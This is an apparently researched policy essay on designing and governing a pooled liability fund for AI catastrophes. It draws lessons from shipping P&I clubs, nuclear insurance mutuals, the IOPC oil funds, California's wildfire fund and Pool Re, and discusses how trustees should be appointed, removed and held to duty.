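Shipowners elect a club's board, mostly from among themselves. The directors approve the rules, set the general level of premiums and calls, and decide the hardest claims. They have their own businesses to run and meet only a few times a year, so managers do the daily work of accepting ships, collecting premiums, appointing lawyers and settling claims. British clubs traditionally hire a separate company to manage them for a fee. Thomas Miller, for example, has managed the UK P&I Club since the nineteenth century. Other clubs, such as Norway's Gard,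 employ their managers directly.

Because the managers own no ships, a shipowner need not read a competitor's accident file for every claim. AI developers would want at least that much distance from one another's claims. However, the board hires the managers and can replace them, so the arrangement does little for claimants.

Club rules list the liabilities that a club covers, but they also give the directors some discretion. Under the omnibus rule, directors can reimburse a loss that is not on the list if it arose from operating ships and they consider it within the club's purpose. Other rules let them reduce or refuse a claim if the owner behaved imprudently, for example by sending a ship on a voyage that was obviously too dangerous. Directors generally do not have to give reasons for these decisions.

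Some discretion of this kind would suit AI, because nobody can list every harm a new model might cause. It lets a pool respond to an unexpected kind of accident without renegotiating every policy. But it means a member can only hope to be paid, and the claimant has even less assurance. If the directors refuse to pay, the injured person can still collect from a solvent shipowner, but may get nothing if the owner is bankrupt. The directors who make that decision represent the firms that would otherwise pay.

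The clubs share large claims with one another. In the 2025–26 policy year, each club bore the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs shared the part between $10 million and $100 million. If a collision produced a $70 million claim, the clubs shared $60 million of it. Reinsurance that the clubs bought together covered most kinds of claim up to about $3.1 billion. Beyond that, the clubs could call on all their members for more money, up to a cap for each ship.

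A club's contribution to the pool depends on its tonnage, its premiums and its claims record. Each club therefore has a reason to care about which ships the others accept, because a badly run fleet in one club can cost shipowners in all the others money. A club that sends many claims to the pool also has a reason to improve, since its contribution goes up.

### "Pay to be paid"

The clubs insure shipowners' liabilities to outsiders, but an outsider often has no right to the club's money. Under a condition in club rules known as "pay to be paid," the club has to reimburse a shipowner only after the shipowner has paid the injured party out of its own funds.

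The condition makes little practical difference while the shipowner is solvent, and clubs often pay claimants directly to save time. It matters when the owner goes bankrupt. Many shipowning companies own only one vessel. If that ship sinks and the company owes $5 million for the cargo, it may have no assets left to pay with. The club then does not have to pay either, because the company has not paid the cargo owner.

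Britain's Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 1930 seemed to solve this problem. When an insured firm became insolvent, the Act transferred its rights under the policy to the person it had harmed. Cargo owners relied on the Act in two cases named after the ships, *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*. In each, the shipowning company owed the cargo owners compensation but had gone into liquidation without paying, so they claimed directly from its club.

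The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided both cases together in 1990, and the clubs won. The judges reasoned that the law transferred to the cargo owners only the rights the shipowners had. Each shipowner had a right to reimbursement only if it paid first, and neither had paid, so the cargo owners could not collect from the clubs. The cargo owners also argued that a promise of indemnity would be worthless to someone too poor to pay first, and that courts had therefore long been willing to order the indemnifier to pay before that person did. The judges replied that they could not order this because the clubs' rules plainly required the shipowner to pay first.

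The decision was a sensible reading of the contract. Clubs can defend the condition because members pool their money to protect one another's businesses, and a member that has stopped paying its calls has arguably lost its claim to that protection. But the result is perverse for compensation, because a member's insolvency releases the pool from paying just when an injured person most needs the money.

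In the earlier example of a $100 billion AI accident, the developer and its insurer could pay $21 billion, and the developer's rivals had committed another $50 billion. If the fund's rules required the developer to pay first, the rivals could keep most or all of that $50 billion once the developer ran out of money. The claimants could receive little more than the 21 cents on the dollar they would have received without a fund.

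A British law that took effect in 2016 removed part of the problem by overriding pay-to-be-paid clauses in most liability insurance. In marine insurance, it overrides them only for death and personal injury, so such a clause can still defeat a claim by the owner of lost cargo, as it defeated the claimants in 1990. International treaties go further for certain kinds of harm, including oil pollution and wreck removal, by requiring ships to carry proof of insurance and allowing claimants to sue the insurer directly, up to a limit.

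Claimants against shipowners can often ask a court to hold the ship, or another ship with the same owner, in port until somebody guarantees payment, and the owner's club usually supplies the guarantee. An AI developer's main assets are harder to seize, because its models can be copied and much of its computing equipment may belong to someone else. The rules of an AI fund, or the law, would therefore need to give claimants a direct right to the fund's money, even if the member goes bankrupt.

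### Does member control prevent accidents?

The best-known evidence comes from nuclear power. According to a 2010 Claims Journal article, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. In the three years before the article, the industry's capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum possible) was above 90 percent. Marvin Fertel, then head of the industry's trade association, credited INPO with helping to ensure that "none of the peers do anything that will hurt the industry as a whole."

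The improvement was large, but it mainly reflects reliability. Good maintenance tends to make a plant both more reliable and safer, and fewer breakdowns put less strain on its safety systems. Yet a reactor can run steadily while a hazard builds up. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though the NRC and INPO had overseen the plant for years.

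It is also hard to say who deserves the credit. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and utilities had strong commercial reasons to keep expensive plants running. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the insurers' pool that covers the plants' liability to the public, also inspects plants, and its *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. Every American nuclear station is subject to all of this at once, so there is no comparable group of American plants outside the system to compare it with.

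Much of the praise for INPO comes from people inside the industry. Fertel was the industry's chief spokesman. Michael Morris, chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. INPO even wrote a section of the official American account, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026). These people know the system best, but they also have reason to defend it against stricter public regulation.

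It is also hard to tell how much shipping's mutual insurance clubs have improved safety. The clubs require members to keep their ships certified by a recognized classification society, which inspects hulls and machinery, and they send their own surveyors to look at ships that worry them. Ships are lost much less often than they were decades ago, but governments, port inspectors, shipbuilders and classification societies all worked on safety during those years too.

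Trout reviews studies of environmental liability insurance and finds that it sometimes appears to make companies less careful about small, frequent pollution, but appears to make them more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from waste tanks. This favors insuring AI catastrophes, but the research concerns insurers in general and is little help in deciding whether members should control them.

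The nuclear record may also transfer poorly because NEIL insures its members' own property. To reduce the cost of broken turbines, it has to prevent turbines from breaking. A liability insurer can also reduce its costs by making claims harder to win. Trout points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, which prevents no accidents. He considers this kind of legal maneuvering the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and he observes it in some cyber insurance.

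Evidence from car insurance suggests that it may not matter much whose insurer pays. Some American states make drivers claim for injuries from their own insurer, while others have them claim from the at-fault driver's insurer. Trout reports that studies comparing these systems find no conclusive difference in accident rates. But car accidents are a weak guide, as he acknowledges, because drivers are about equally likely to injure and to be injured. A few AI developers could harm millions of people who have no similar power to harm them.

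NEIL and the clubs are good evidence that firms will accept intrusive inspections and unpredictable bills from an organization they own, and that such an organization can last for decades. The evidence that member ownership caused the gains in safety is much weaker, and it is weakest for pools that pay outsiders.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

A pool can survive with few members. NEIL also has too few to average out its losses, and *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* warned in 2020 that its results were volatile partly for that reason and partly because it depends on one industry and two main products. NEIL manages this by limiting how much it promises to pay. The Texas plant's three policies came to $2.75 billion, and NEIL (2025) aims to hold enough money for two losses at the policy limit, which would be $5.5 billion at that plant's limits.

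The same method would produce a fairly small AI fund. Suppose five developers each bought the $2 billion of cover that Trout suggests, at the 6 to 10 percent he expects outside insurers to charge for smaller policies. Together they would pay $600 million to $1 billion a year in premiums. A call of ten times the premium would raise another $6 billion to $10 billion if all five could pay it, including the one that had just caused the accident. That would pay out several policies at their limits, but it would cover at most a tenth of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe.

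Differences in members' size would cause more trouble on the board. A mutual might have six members that pay 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 percent of its premiums. If each member has one vote, the four smallest can outvote the two largest while paying only 35 percent of the premiums. If votes follow premiums, the two largest hold 65 percent and can set the safety standards for all six. The smaller developers might reasonably suspect that those standards were designed to be expensive for them. A shipping club has less of this problem because it usually has hundreds of members, few of which could dominate it alone.

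AI developers also compete more directly than nuclear utilities did when INPO began. Most American utilities then had a regional monopoly and charged prices that state regulators approved, so a utility whose engineers inspected another's plant could not use what they learned to take its customers. INPO survived when competition later came to parts of the electricity business, so rivalry does not make peer review impossible. But an engineer who inspected another AI company's unreleased model would see what the two companies compete over.

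NEIL and INPO also work alongside a regulator that can close a plant. AI developers need no comparable license to build and release a model in the United States. A reckless developer expelled from a voluntary mutual could therefore carry on without insurance. Expulsion would be a serious threat if the law required membership, but a board of competitors could then put a rival out of business. The nuclear industry had a partial remedy in its earlier years, when a pool of ordinary insurers also sold property cover and a utility rejected by the mutual could turn to it instead.

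Of the conditions, speed of change fits AI worst. Nuclear plants run for decades, and a good rule for inspecting pipes stays useful for years. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and the system the mutual insured in December could be very different from the one it inspected in January. They also find that the worst incidents have become more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

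A short loss history hinders inspection less than it hinders pricing. INPO was able to examine how nuclear plants trained their operators without a long record of meltdowns. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that insurers test AI systems directly, much as companies hire people to try to break into their own networks, and use the results in place of missing claims data. This could also work for a mutual, but AI companies would first have to agree on which test results make a system safe enough, and they have less established practice to draw on than nuclear engineers had.

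On pricing, Trout distinguishes dangers that insurers know about but cannot measure well from dangers they have not imagined. His case studies suggest that insurers have coped fairly well with the first kind, including reactor accidents, and badly with the second, including the September 11, 2001 attacks and Covid-19 business closures. Retrospective calls give a mutual some protection against bad guesses, because members pay according to the losses that actually occur, until the calls reach their cap.

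## What happens when a public body runs the pool?

A public body can collect money from an industry without letting the industry vote on how to spend it. That would avoid the shipping clubs' main conflict of interest, which is that directors represent the firms that pay, but it would involve politicians in the decisions. Three existing pools combine industry money with public control. Governments run the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which oil companies finance. California officials oversee a wildfire fund financed by electric utilities and their customers. In Britain, insurers own the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re, but the Treasury guarantees it and has gained much of the control over it.

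### Oil companies pay and governments vote

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil that reached British and French beaches. Governments responded with treaties that split the cost of such spills between shipowners and oil companies. Under the current versions, agreed in 1992, the shipowner owes compensation even if it was careful, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The 1992 Fund covers losses above that limit until total compensation reaches 203 million of the International Monetary Fund's accounting units, a little under $300 million. Countries that want more protection can join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to 750 million units, or roughly $1 billion.

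A company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year. All contributors pay the same rate per tonne. The Fund bills them after a major spill, much as a mutual makes a retrospective call. A Japanese refinery may therefore help pay for a spill off Spain from a tanker it never hired.

The oil companies have no vote because a treaty between states created the Fund. Their interests still affect decisions, since a government with large refineries may want lower levies. But the same government may also have a long coastline and want generous payments to its fishers, so it has to weigh both interests.

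Every member state has one vote in the Assembly, which sets the budget and levies and elects the Director. A smaller Executive Committee decides difficult claims and questions of principle. According to IOPC Funds (1996), the Assembly originally gave the committee 15 members, who served one-year terms, and barred any state from serving more than two terms in a row. The Director runs the secretariat in London and settles claims within the authority the states have given him.

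The Director serves for five years. Gaute Sivertsen took office in January 2022 after representing Norway at the Funds' meetings for almost 30 years and chairing the Assembly for more than ten, according to Comité Maritime International's *Meeting our Consultative Members*. He knew the organization well, but he also came from the group of officials who now supervise him.

The Audit Body checks the organization's finances and does not decide claims. IOPC Funds' *Election of Members of the Joint Audit Body* (2026) reports that the states set it up in 2001 to strengthen their oversight of internal controls, financial reporting and risk. States nominate six of its seven members, and the Assembly's chair nominates the seventh, an outside expert in finance and auditing. Members serve three-year terms and can serve a second, according to IOPC Funds (2020). A separate external auditor examines the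 accounts, the Audit Body recommends whether to approve them, and the Assembly votes.

Claimants who reject the Fund's assessment can sue it in the courts of the member country where the damage occurred. This gives them a direct right to the pool's money even if the shipowner is bankrupt, a right that the cargo owners in *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island* lacked. It also means that the courts, not the governments on the Executive Committee, make the final decision on a disputed claim.

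### Reduced payments after the *Prestige* spill

The Fund's limit became a serious problem in November 2002, when the tanker *Prestige* broke up off northwestern Spain. The shipowner and the Fund together could pay at most about €171.5 million, while early estimates put the damage at around €1 billion. The treaty requires pro rata payment when valid claims exceed the limit, so the Executive Committee had to choose what percentage of each claim to pay before it knew the total.

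In May 2003 the committee set initial payments at 15 percent of proven losses, so a fishing business with a proven loss of €100,000 could collect €15,000 at first. The committee later doubled the rate, with safeguards in case claims were larger than expected. Spanish courts settled the final amounts only in 2018 and put the damage at well over €1 billion.

The government paid many Spanish victims sooner, using public money, and in return they transferred their claims against the Fund to the state. The oil companies' liability stayed within its limit, and Spanish taxpayers covered much of the remaining loss.

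Private claimants did better after an earlier spill, when the *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999. The Fund at first paid 50 percent of each claim. The French government and the oil company Total, which both had large claims, then agreed to collect only if money remained after everyone else had been paid. That allowed the Fund to raise the percentage in steps, and by 2003 it was paying the other claimants in full. An AI fund could write into its rules that public bodies are paid last, so that small claimants would not depend on a government's generosity after an accident.

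### California's fund reimburses the utilities

California's utilities have a problem like the one a judgment-proof AI developer would have. State courts generally make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was careful. In January 2019 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) filed for bankruptcy because it expected more than $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. Six months later the legislature created the California Wildfire Fund, which PG&E joined along with Southern California Edison (Edison) and San Diego Gas & Electric.

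The California Wildfire Fund was designed to pay out about $21 billion, funded by utilities and a surcharge on their customers' bills. The utilities cannot pass their own contributions on to customers, so shareholders bear them, according to the fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). A $2 billion state loan, repaid by 2023, let the fund start before most of the money had arrived. By June 30, 2026, utilities had contributed $9.6 billion and customers about $5.1 billion, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the public body that oversees the fund. The customer surcharge continues until 2036.

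The Council has nine members. Four are the governor, the state treasurer, the insurance commissioner and the secretary for natural resources, or their deputies. Legislative leaders appoint two more, and the governor appoints three members of the public. Since the governor also chooses the natural resources secretary, the governor holds or fills five of the nine seats. No seat is reserved for utilities or fire victims.

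The California Earthquake Authority, a quasi-public insurer, runs the fund day to day, but the utility settles victims' claims. The utility pays the first $1 billion of each year's wildfire claims and then asks the fund to reimburse the rest. The Authority hires Sedgwick, a claims management company, to check whether the utility used "reasonable business judgment" in its settlements. For the 2021 Dixie fire, Sedgwick examined almost a quarter of the claims sent for reimbursement, which accounted for about 60 percent of the money.

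This check mainly protects the fund from paying too much. A victim who thinks an offer is too low has to refuse it and sue the utility. So although the utilities have no votes on the Council, they still handle the decision that matters most to an injured person.

The Council also has trouble checking how the Authority handles claims. California law requires the Council to meet in public, and the narrow exceptions do not cover confidential settlements. Its members can therefore discuss totals and procedures but not individual claims. Despite this limit, they had rated the Authority's claims handling for 2025. Most gave it four or five out of five, but one gave it two. In August 2026 the Authority asked the Council whether to seek a change in the law.

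### A careless utility may have to pay the money back

After the fund has paid a utility, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates utilities' prices, decides whether the utility acted prudently. If it didn't, the utility must repay some or all of the money. The governor also appoints the commissioners, so governors influence both the fund and the decision on how much a utility must repay.

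The 2019 law favors the utility in two ways. If the utility had a valid safety certificate from the state, the commission presumes it acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. The law also generally caps repayments over three years at 20 percent of the shareholders' investment in the utility's power lines, unless the utility consciously or willfully disregarded safety.

The cap helps a company that causes harm keep operating, but it weakens the fund's recourse against that company. If an AI fund copied the cap and paid $50 billion for an accident caused by a developer with $20 billion in equity, the developer would have to repay at most $4 billion over three years. Other members would bear most of the loss even if the developer had been plainly careless.

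PG&E is the first utility to go through this process. In November 2025 it asked the commission to approve its costs for the Dixie fire and the 2019 Kincade fire. The fund had paid $1.13 billion for the two fires by June 2026, and PG&E might have to repay none or all of that, depending on the outcome. A proposed decision was due on November 13, 2026, with a possible six-month extension. The decision will be the first real evidence of how strictly the state treats a utility that has drawn on the fund.

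The Kincade fire also shows a weakness in the fund, which by law can reimburse only 40 percent of a claim if the utility was in bankruptcy when the fire started, as PG&E was. PG&E expected $1.325 billion in liabilities, so the fund would pay $130 million of the $325 million above the threshold. PG&E survived and could cover the rest, but a bankrupt AI developer might not be able to.

Unlike the nuclear mutual NEIL, the California fund has little power to prevent accidents. It cannot order a utility to switch off a dangerous line, and other agencies supervise fire prevention. In 2026 one of those agencies allowed Edison to bury fewer power lines than planned and insulate more instead, to match the spending regulators had approved. That may have been a sensible use of money, but the fund did not make the decision and would have to pay if it led to a fire.

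### The Eaton fire and the 2025 rescue

On January 7, 2025, the Eaton fire started near Edison's power lines outside Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. Edison has said its equipment probably helped start the fire but has not admitted legal responsibility.

The fire could exhaust the original fund. Insurers had paid their customers about $8 billion by March 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026), and they can seek to recover that money from Edison. Estimates of the final insured loss range from $7 billion to nearly $23 billion. The total cost could reach $45 billion, according to KESQ's *SCE’s wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims* (2026). The fund would stay solvent under the lower estimates but not the highest.

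Edison made the fire eligible for the fund by settling a claim, and it reported the settlement on September 12, 2025, while investigators were still looking for the cause. A fire qualifies if investigators or a court blame a utility, or if a utility settles a claim and a court approves the dismissal of the case. The settlement rule spares victims a long wait for an official finding, but it also lets the accused utility decide when to open the fund.

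A week later the governor signed SB 254, a law that closed the original account to fires that began after September 19, 2025, and created another for later fires. According to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2025), legislators acted before they knew whether the Eaton fire would qualify because they were worried about the fund's long-term capacity. Von Kaenel (2025), in *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*, describes the law as adding $18 billion in anticipation of Edison's needs, but the new account cannot pay for the Eaton fire. It is meant to keep the utilities covered if that fire empties the old account.

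Most of the new $18 billion would not arrive for years. Customers would contribute $9 billion from 2036 to 2045, and utilities would contribute $5.1 billion from 2029 to 2045. The utilities would owe another $3.9 billion only if claims were likely to exhaust the account. In mid-2026 the account held nothing, so a large fire in the next few years would force the state to borrow against future payments. The right to start collecting expires at the end of 2028, and in August 2026 the Authority was preparing to use it before another fire occurred.

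The promised amount may also be too small. The Authority's study estimated that the fund would need $36 billion to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years. The Authority still told legislators that the fund was not in its last three years, mainly because the new account existed.

### Faster payment, but perhaps less of it

Edison began taking claims directly from victims in October 2025. T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026) reports that by October 30, 2026, Edison had offered about $1.1 billion to more than 8,000 claimants and paid more than $625 million. Edison's spokesperson told KESQ that an offer takes about 35 days and a check follows within 30 days of a signed agreement, which is fast for a disaster of this size.

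Anyone who accepts Edison's offer must give up the right to sue. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog and lawyers for victims say the offers may cover only 53 to 73 percent of the cost of rebuilding. The lawyers have a financial interest in lawsuits. But an acceptance rate of nearly 80 percent doesn't prove the offers are fair, because people who have lost their homes may need money immediately. Edison also cites a survey in which 82 percent of participants approved of the program. The survey questioned 120 people who had already been paid, according to CBS News' *SoCal Edison pays Eaton Fire victims more than $314 million*. The first test trial, set for January 2027, should provide a better basis for judging the offers.

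The state fund has agreed to advance money to Edison so that Edison can settle early without borrowing at a higher cost. An AI fund that reimbursed developers would need to offer similar advances. Otherwise, if a developer could not pay first, claimants would face something like the shipping clubs' "pay to be paid" condition.

### The Treasury's price for guaranteeing Pool Re

Pool Re, a British mutual reinsurer for terrorism, began under the control of the insurers that pay into it. After the Irish Republican Army bombed London's financial district in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism against commercial property in Britain. Insurers formed Pool Re in response in 1993, and they own it. Member insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial property customers who ask for it. They keep part of the risk and pass the rest to Pool Re.

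Pool Re pays claims from its reserves of several billion pounds and from more than £2 billion of reinsurance bought from private companies. If that is not enough, the Treasury supplies the rest, without limit, and Pool Re repays it from future premiums. Pool Re never needed this help in its first three decades.

The guarantee gave the Treasury power over decisions that a mutual's board would normally make. The Treasury must certify that an attack was terrorism before Pool Re's cover applies, although an independent tribunal can overrule a refusal. Pool Re also needs the government's agreement to change the scheme's main terms.

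In June 2017, for example, terrorists attacked people at London Bridge and Borough Market. Police closed the market for more than a week, and many traders lost income without suffering any property damage. Pool Re could not extend its cover to such losses until Parliament changed the law in 2019, because the 1993 law that authorized its unlimited public guarantee applied only to losses that resulted from property damage. A member-run club could have used an omnibus rule to pay for an unexpected loss without waiting for legislation.

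Britain's statistics office later classified Pool Re as part of the public sector, and the Treasury now treats it as one of its arm's-length bodies. The insurers still own the company but have lost much of the freedom owners usually have. This is reasonable, because taxpayers could lose far more than the insurers could.

Pool Re is a weaker model for deciding claims against AI developers. Its members insure buildings against attacks by other people, so they have no misconduct of their own to hide, as a developer might. Treasury control is also meant to protect taxpayers, whose interests may conflict with claimants'. If the Treasury had to certify an AI catastrophe, it would have a financial reason to refuse. The independent tribunal would therefore be worth copying even if the rest of the arrangement were not.

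### How the pools compare

| Pool | Independence from payers | Exposure to politics | Speed | Solvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOPC Funds | High; oil companies have no vote and claimants can go to court | Moderate; governments set the rules and may also be claimants | Slow after a very large spill | Can bill contributors after a spill, but only up to the treaty limit |
| California Wildfire Fund | Mixed; utilities have no seats but settle the claims | High; one state's politicians set the money and the rules | Fast for victims who accept an offer; court cases take years | Doubtful after the Eaton fire |
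| Pool Re | Mixed; insurers own it but the Treasury controls key terms | Moderate; major changes need government or Parliament | Not tested by a loss large enough to need the guarantee | Very strong because of the guarantee |

Each pool's solvency depends less on who governs it than on what governments promised. The oil funds can stay solvent because they reduce payments to claimants, whereas Pool Re can promise full payment because taxpayers back it. California has promised neither a fixed percentage to victims nor an unlimited guarantee to utilities, so victims and utilities both depend on the legislature.

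### The case for public control

Claimants have good reason to want someone other than the defendants to run a fund. The oil funds are the best evidence that this can work. Their contributors have paid for decades without controlling the decisions, and claimants have been able to go to court. California's experience suggests that public oversight is not enough if the payers still negotiate every settlement.

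Governments can also require every developer to pay into the pool without giving competitors power over one another. Officials may still favor one company, but unlike a rival developer, they would not gain customers by driving another out of the market.

Accountability is another advantage. CSIS worries about leaving public safety standards to private insurers, which do not answer to voters and have no duty to consider public interests beyond their own losses. Unlike INPO, which keeps its findings on nuclear plants private, California's Council publishes its accounts, its minutes and even its members' criticisms of the administrator. This openness has made it difficult for the Council to deal with confidential claims, but outsiders can at least find out about the problem.

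The argument becomes stronger when taxpayers bear part of the risk. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop, introduced in stages, for AI catastrophes that private insurers cannot absorb. If the government takes on this risk, it should be able to inspect the fund and set conditions, as the British Treasury does.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that governments support vaccines and nuclear power partly because both benefit the public, and questions whether private AI development deserves the same treatment. This is a good objection to a free government guarantee, but a weaker one to public control of the developers' own money, which need not put any taxpayers' money at risk.

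### Politicians have interests too

Appointments can shift a public fund's priorities without any change in its rules. A governor who wants low electricity prices may prefer appointees who protect utilities' finances, while one facing angry fire victims may prefer appointees who put victims' claims first. With an AI fund, a national government might resist large payouts to keep its developers ahead of foreign rivals. Limits on removing appointees can reduce political pressure on them, but cannot stop a legislature from changing the law.

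California's recent history shows how exposed a publicly run fund can be to political pressure. The Authority's 2026 study set out options for changing who pays for wildfires but left the hardest choices to elected officials (von Kaenel, 2026, *Wildfire report ups pressure on California to overhaul insurance, utilities*). Governor Gavin Newsom then tried to reduce what utilities would owe after fires they cause. Protesters carried signs reading "No Utility Bailout," and by the end of August he had settled for a narrower deal (LAist, 2026, *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal*). Public debate gave victims a chance to resist, which members of a private pool might never have given them. But it also left utilities unsure what rules would apply to their next fire.

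Governments may also take the money for other purposes. Wisconsin runs a fund, financed by doctors and hospitals, that pays the part of malpractice awards that exceeds their ordinary insurance. In 2007 the legislature moved $200 million from it to help pay for Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. The Wisconsin Medical Society sued, and in 2010 the state's supreme court ordered the legislature to return the money because the health care providers had a protected property interest in it. An AI fund would need similar protection, preferably for claimants as well as contributors. In California, any money left when the wildfire fund closes goes to the state's general budget, and the legislature has only stated that it intends the money to support fire prevention.

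Underfunding is harder to challenge in court. The American fund for coal miners with black lung disease relies on a coal tax, which for years brought in too little to cover benefits and interest on the fund's debt. Congress let the tax rate fall by more than half in 2019, even though the fund already owed the Treasury billions of dollars. Coal companies saved money immediately, and taxpayers later bore the cost of the shortfall. AI developers would have the same reason to lobby for a small levy in the years before an accident.

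A bailout is more likely when a fund is too small, and people may expect one even more if the fund is public. California created its wildfire fund after one utility went bankrupt, then promised more money through a second account when a fire threatened to empty the fund. In March 2026 Edison still assumed, for accounting purposes, that the fund would cover it for about 20 years. The second account makes that assumption more reasonable, but it gives utilities less reason to worry about emptying the fund.

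Tran warns that governments often respond to fast-moving crises with improvised and politically driven measures. Agreeing the terms of public support beforehand would help. Pool Re, for example, pays for its guarantee every year and must repay any money it draws, so the insurers cannot treat public support as free.

A promise to repay would be much less credible for AI. If a government lent $50 billion to a fund whose members paid $1 billion a year in premiums, repayment would take 50 years even without interest and leave the fund nothing for other accidents. Unless the government charged developers far more, taxpayers would probably bear much of the loss, even if the agreement called the money a loan.

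## Who should appoint the trustees, and who may remove them?

After a serious accident, the trustees may have to spend billions of dollars of the developers' money on people the developers never dealt with. They may be less willing to do so if a developer chose them or a politician can dismiss them. Their legal duty also matters, because it determines whose interests they must put first and who can sue them.

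### Whom do the trustees serve?

A mutual insurer's directors owe their duty to the company, and in practice to its members. They must be honest and reasonably careful, but courts rarely overrule an honest business decision. If a policy's wording is unclear, the directors can consider what paying a claim would cost the members. An insurer must treat its own policyholders fairly, but in most American states it owes much less to the people those policyholders injure.

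A trustee holds property for someone else. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, requires trustees to act solely in the beneficiaries' interests and to treat them impartially. If a fund's founding deed named claimants as the beneficiaries, a trustee who refused a valid claim to spare the developers a retrospective call would break the law, and the claimant could sue.

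A fund with $50 billion might face $30 billion in clearly valid claims and another $8 billion in claims for lost business income, which its rules may or may not cover. If the fund were a mutual, its directors could prefer to read the rules narrowly because that would save their members $8 billion. Trustees for the claimants could not count that saving as a reason to refuse, but they would not have to approve every claim. If valid claims already exceeded $50 billion, paying for lost income would leave less for everyone else, including people who had not yet claimed.

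The developers would probably write the deed, and they could weaken this duty without removing it. If leftover money returns to them, they are beneficiaries too, and the trustees owe them some impartiality. Their interest under the deed should therefore begin only after the fund has paid every valid claim. The developers might also excuse trustees from liability for mistakes. Under the code, a deed can excuse ordinary carelessness but not bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries.

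Naming the beneficiaries is also awkward because nobody can identify them until an accident happens. The Uniform Trust Code accepts a description such as "people injured by a covered accident" if someone can apply it later, although some states limit how long a trust can wait to identify its beneficiaries. Before an accident, no claimant would have a reason to watch the trustees. State attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts, but a trust that pays companies' legal debts might not count as a charity. A legislature could solve both problems by creating the trust in a statute and giving a public official the power to enforce it.

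A trust can also have no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe one that they helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Its trustees elect some of the company's directors and must use that power to pursue a stated purpose, the development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company can enforce the trust agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough. If a liability fund copied this arrangement, injured people could not sue the trustees for paying too little, even though developers could sue them for paying too much.

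A broad purpose is hard to enforce. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A compensation fund is easier to judge because a court can compare what a claimant lost with what the trustees paid.

### When members vote

The developers have good reasons to want to appoint some of the trustees, since they understand the technology and would choose people who can tell a weak claim from a strong one. A trustee they chose would still owe a duty to the claimants, but might be influenced by who made the appointment. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* raised the same concern in 2023 about the directors whom Anthropic's trustees elect, who also have responsibilities to shareholders.

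The developers would need a way to vote on the trustees they appoint, and the number of votes a firm holds can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose firms A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, in proportion to what they pay, and electing a trustee takes 51. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on how many of the groups with enough votes to win would lose if a given firm left.

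| Winning group | Votes | Firms whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

Firm A appears five times in the last column, B and C three times each, and D once, for a total of 12. Their shares of voting power are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B pays 50% more than C but has the same influence over who becomes a trustee.

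Raising the threshold can make matters worse. If the founders required 61 votes to remove a trustee, to prevent removal by a narrow majority, A could block any removal because B, C and D have only 60 votes together. A's share of voting power would rise to one half, while C's would fall from a quarter to a tenth.

One large member could also outvote all the others combined. Anthropic's seven co-founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters after its public offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they vote together, they can decide any of these matters that needs a simple majority, however the public investors vote. A developer that paid more than half of a fund's contributions could do the same unless the rules capped its votes.

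The index treats every combination of firms as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some of them have financial ties. Google, for example, builds frontier models and will hold nonvoting shares in Anthropic, according to thezvi. If A and D always voted together, the other two firms could never outvote them, and A and D's combined share of power would rise from one half to three fifths. A fund could count closely linked firms as a single voter when it applies a cap.

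### Claimants, courts and committees

Claimants have the strongest interest in good trustees, but there are no claimants until an accident happens. Consumer groups, hospitals or city governments could choose trustees on behalf of future claimants, although each would think first of the harms it knows best.

After an accident, claimants would disagree about how to vote. Suppose one company lost $5 billion in revenue and 100,000 people lost $20,000 each, or $2 billion in total. If votes were proportional to claims, the company could outvote all 100,000 people. If each claimant had one vote, the company would have almost no say over the fund's largest claim. People who discover their injuries years later could not vote under either rule.

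American bankruptcy law has a partial answer to this problem. When a company sets up a trust to pay asbestos claims and wants protection from later lawsuits, the court must appoint a legal representative for people who have not yet claimed. An AI fund could have such a representative from the beginning and let that person choose a trustee.

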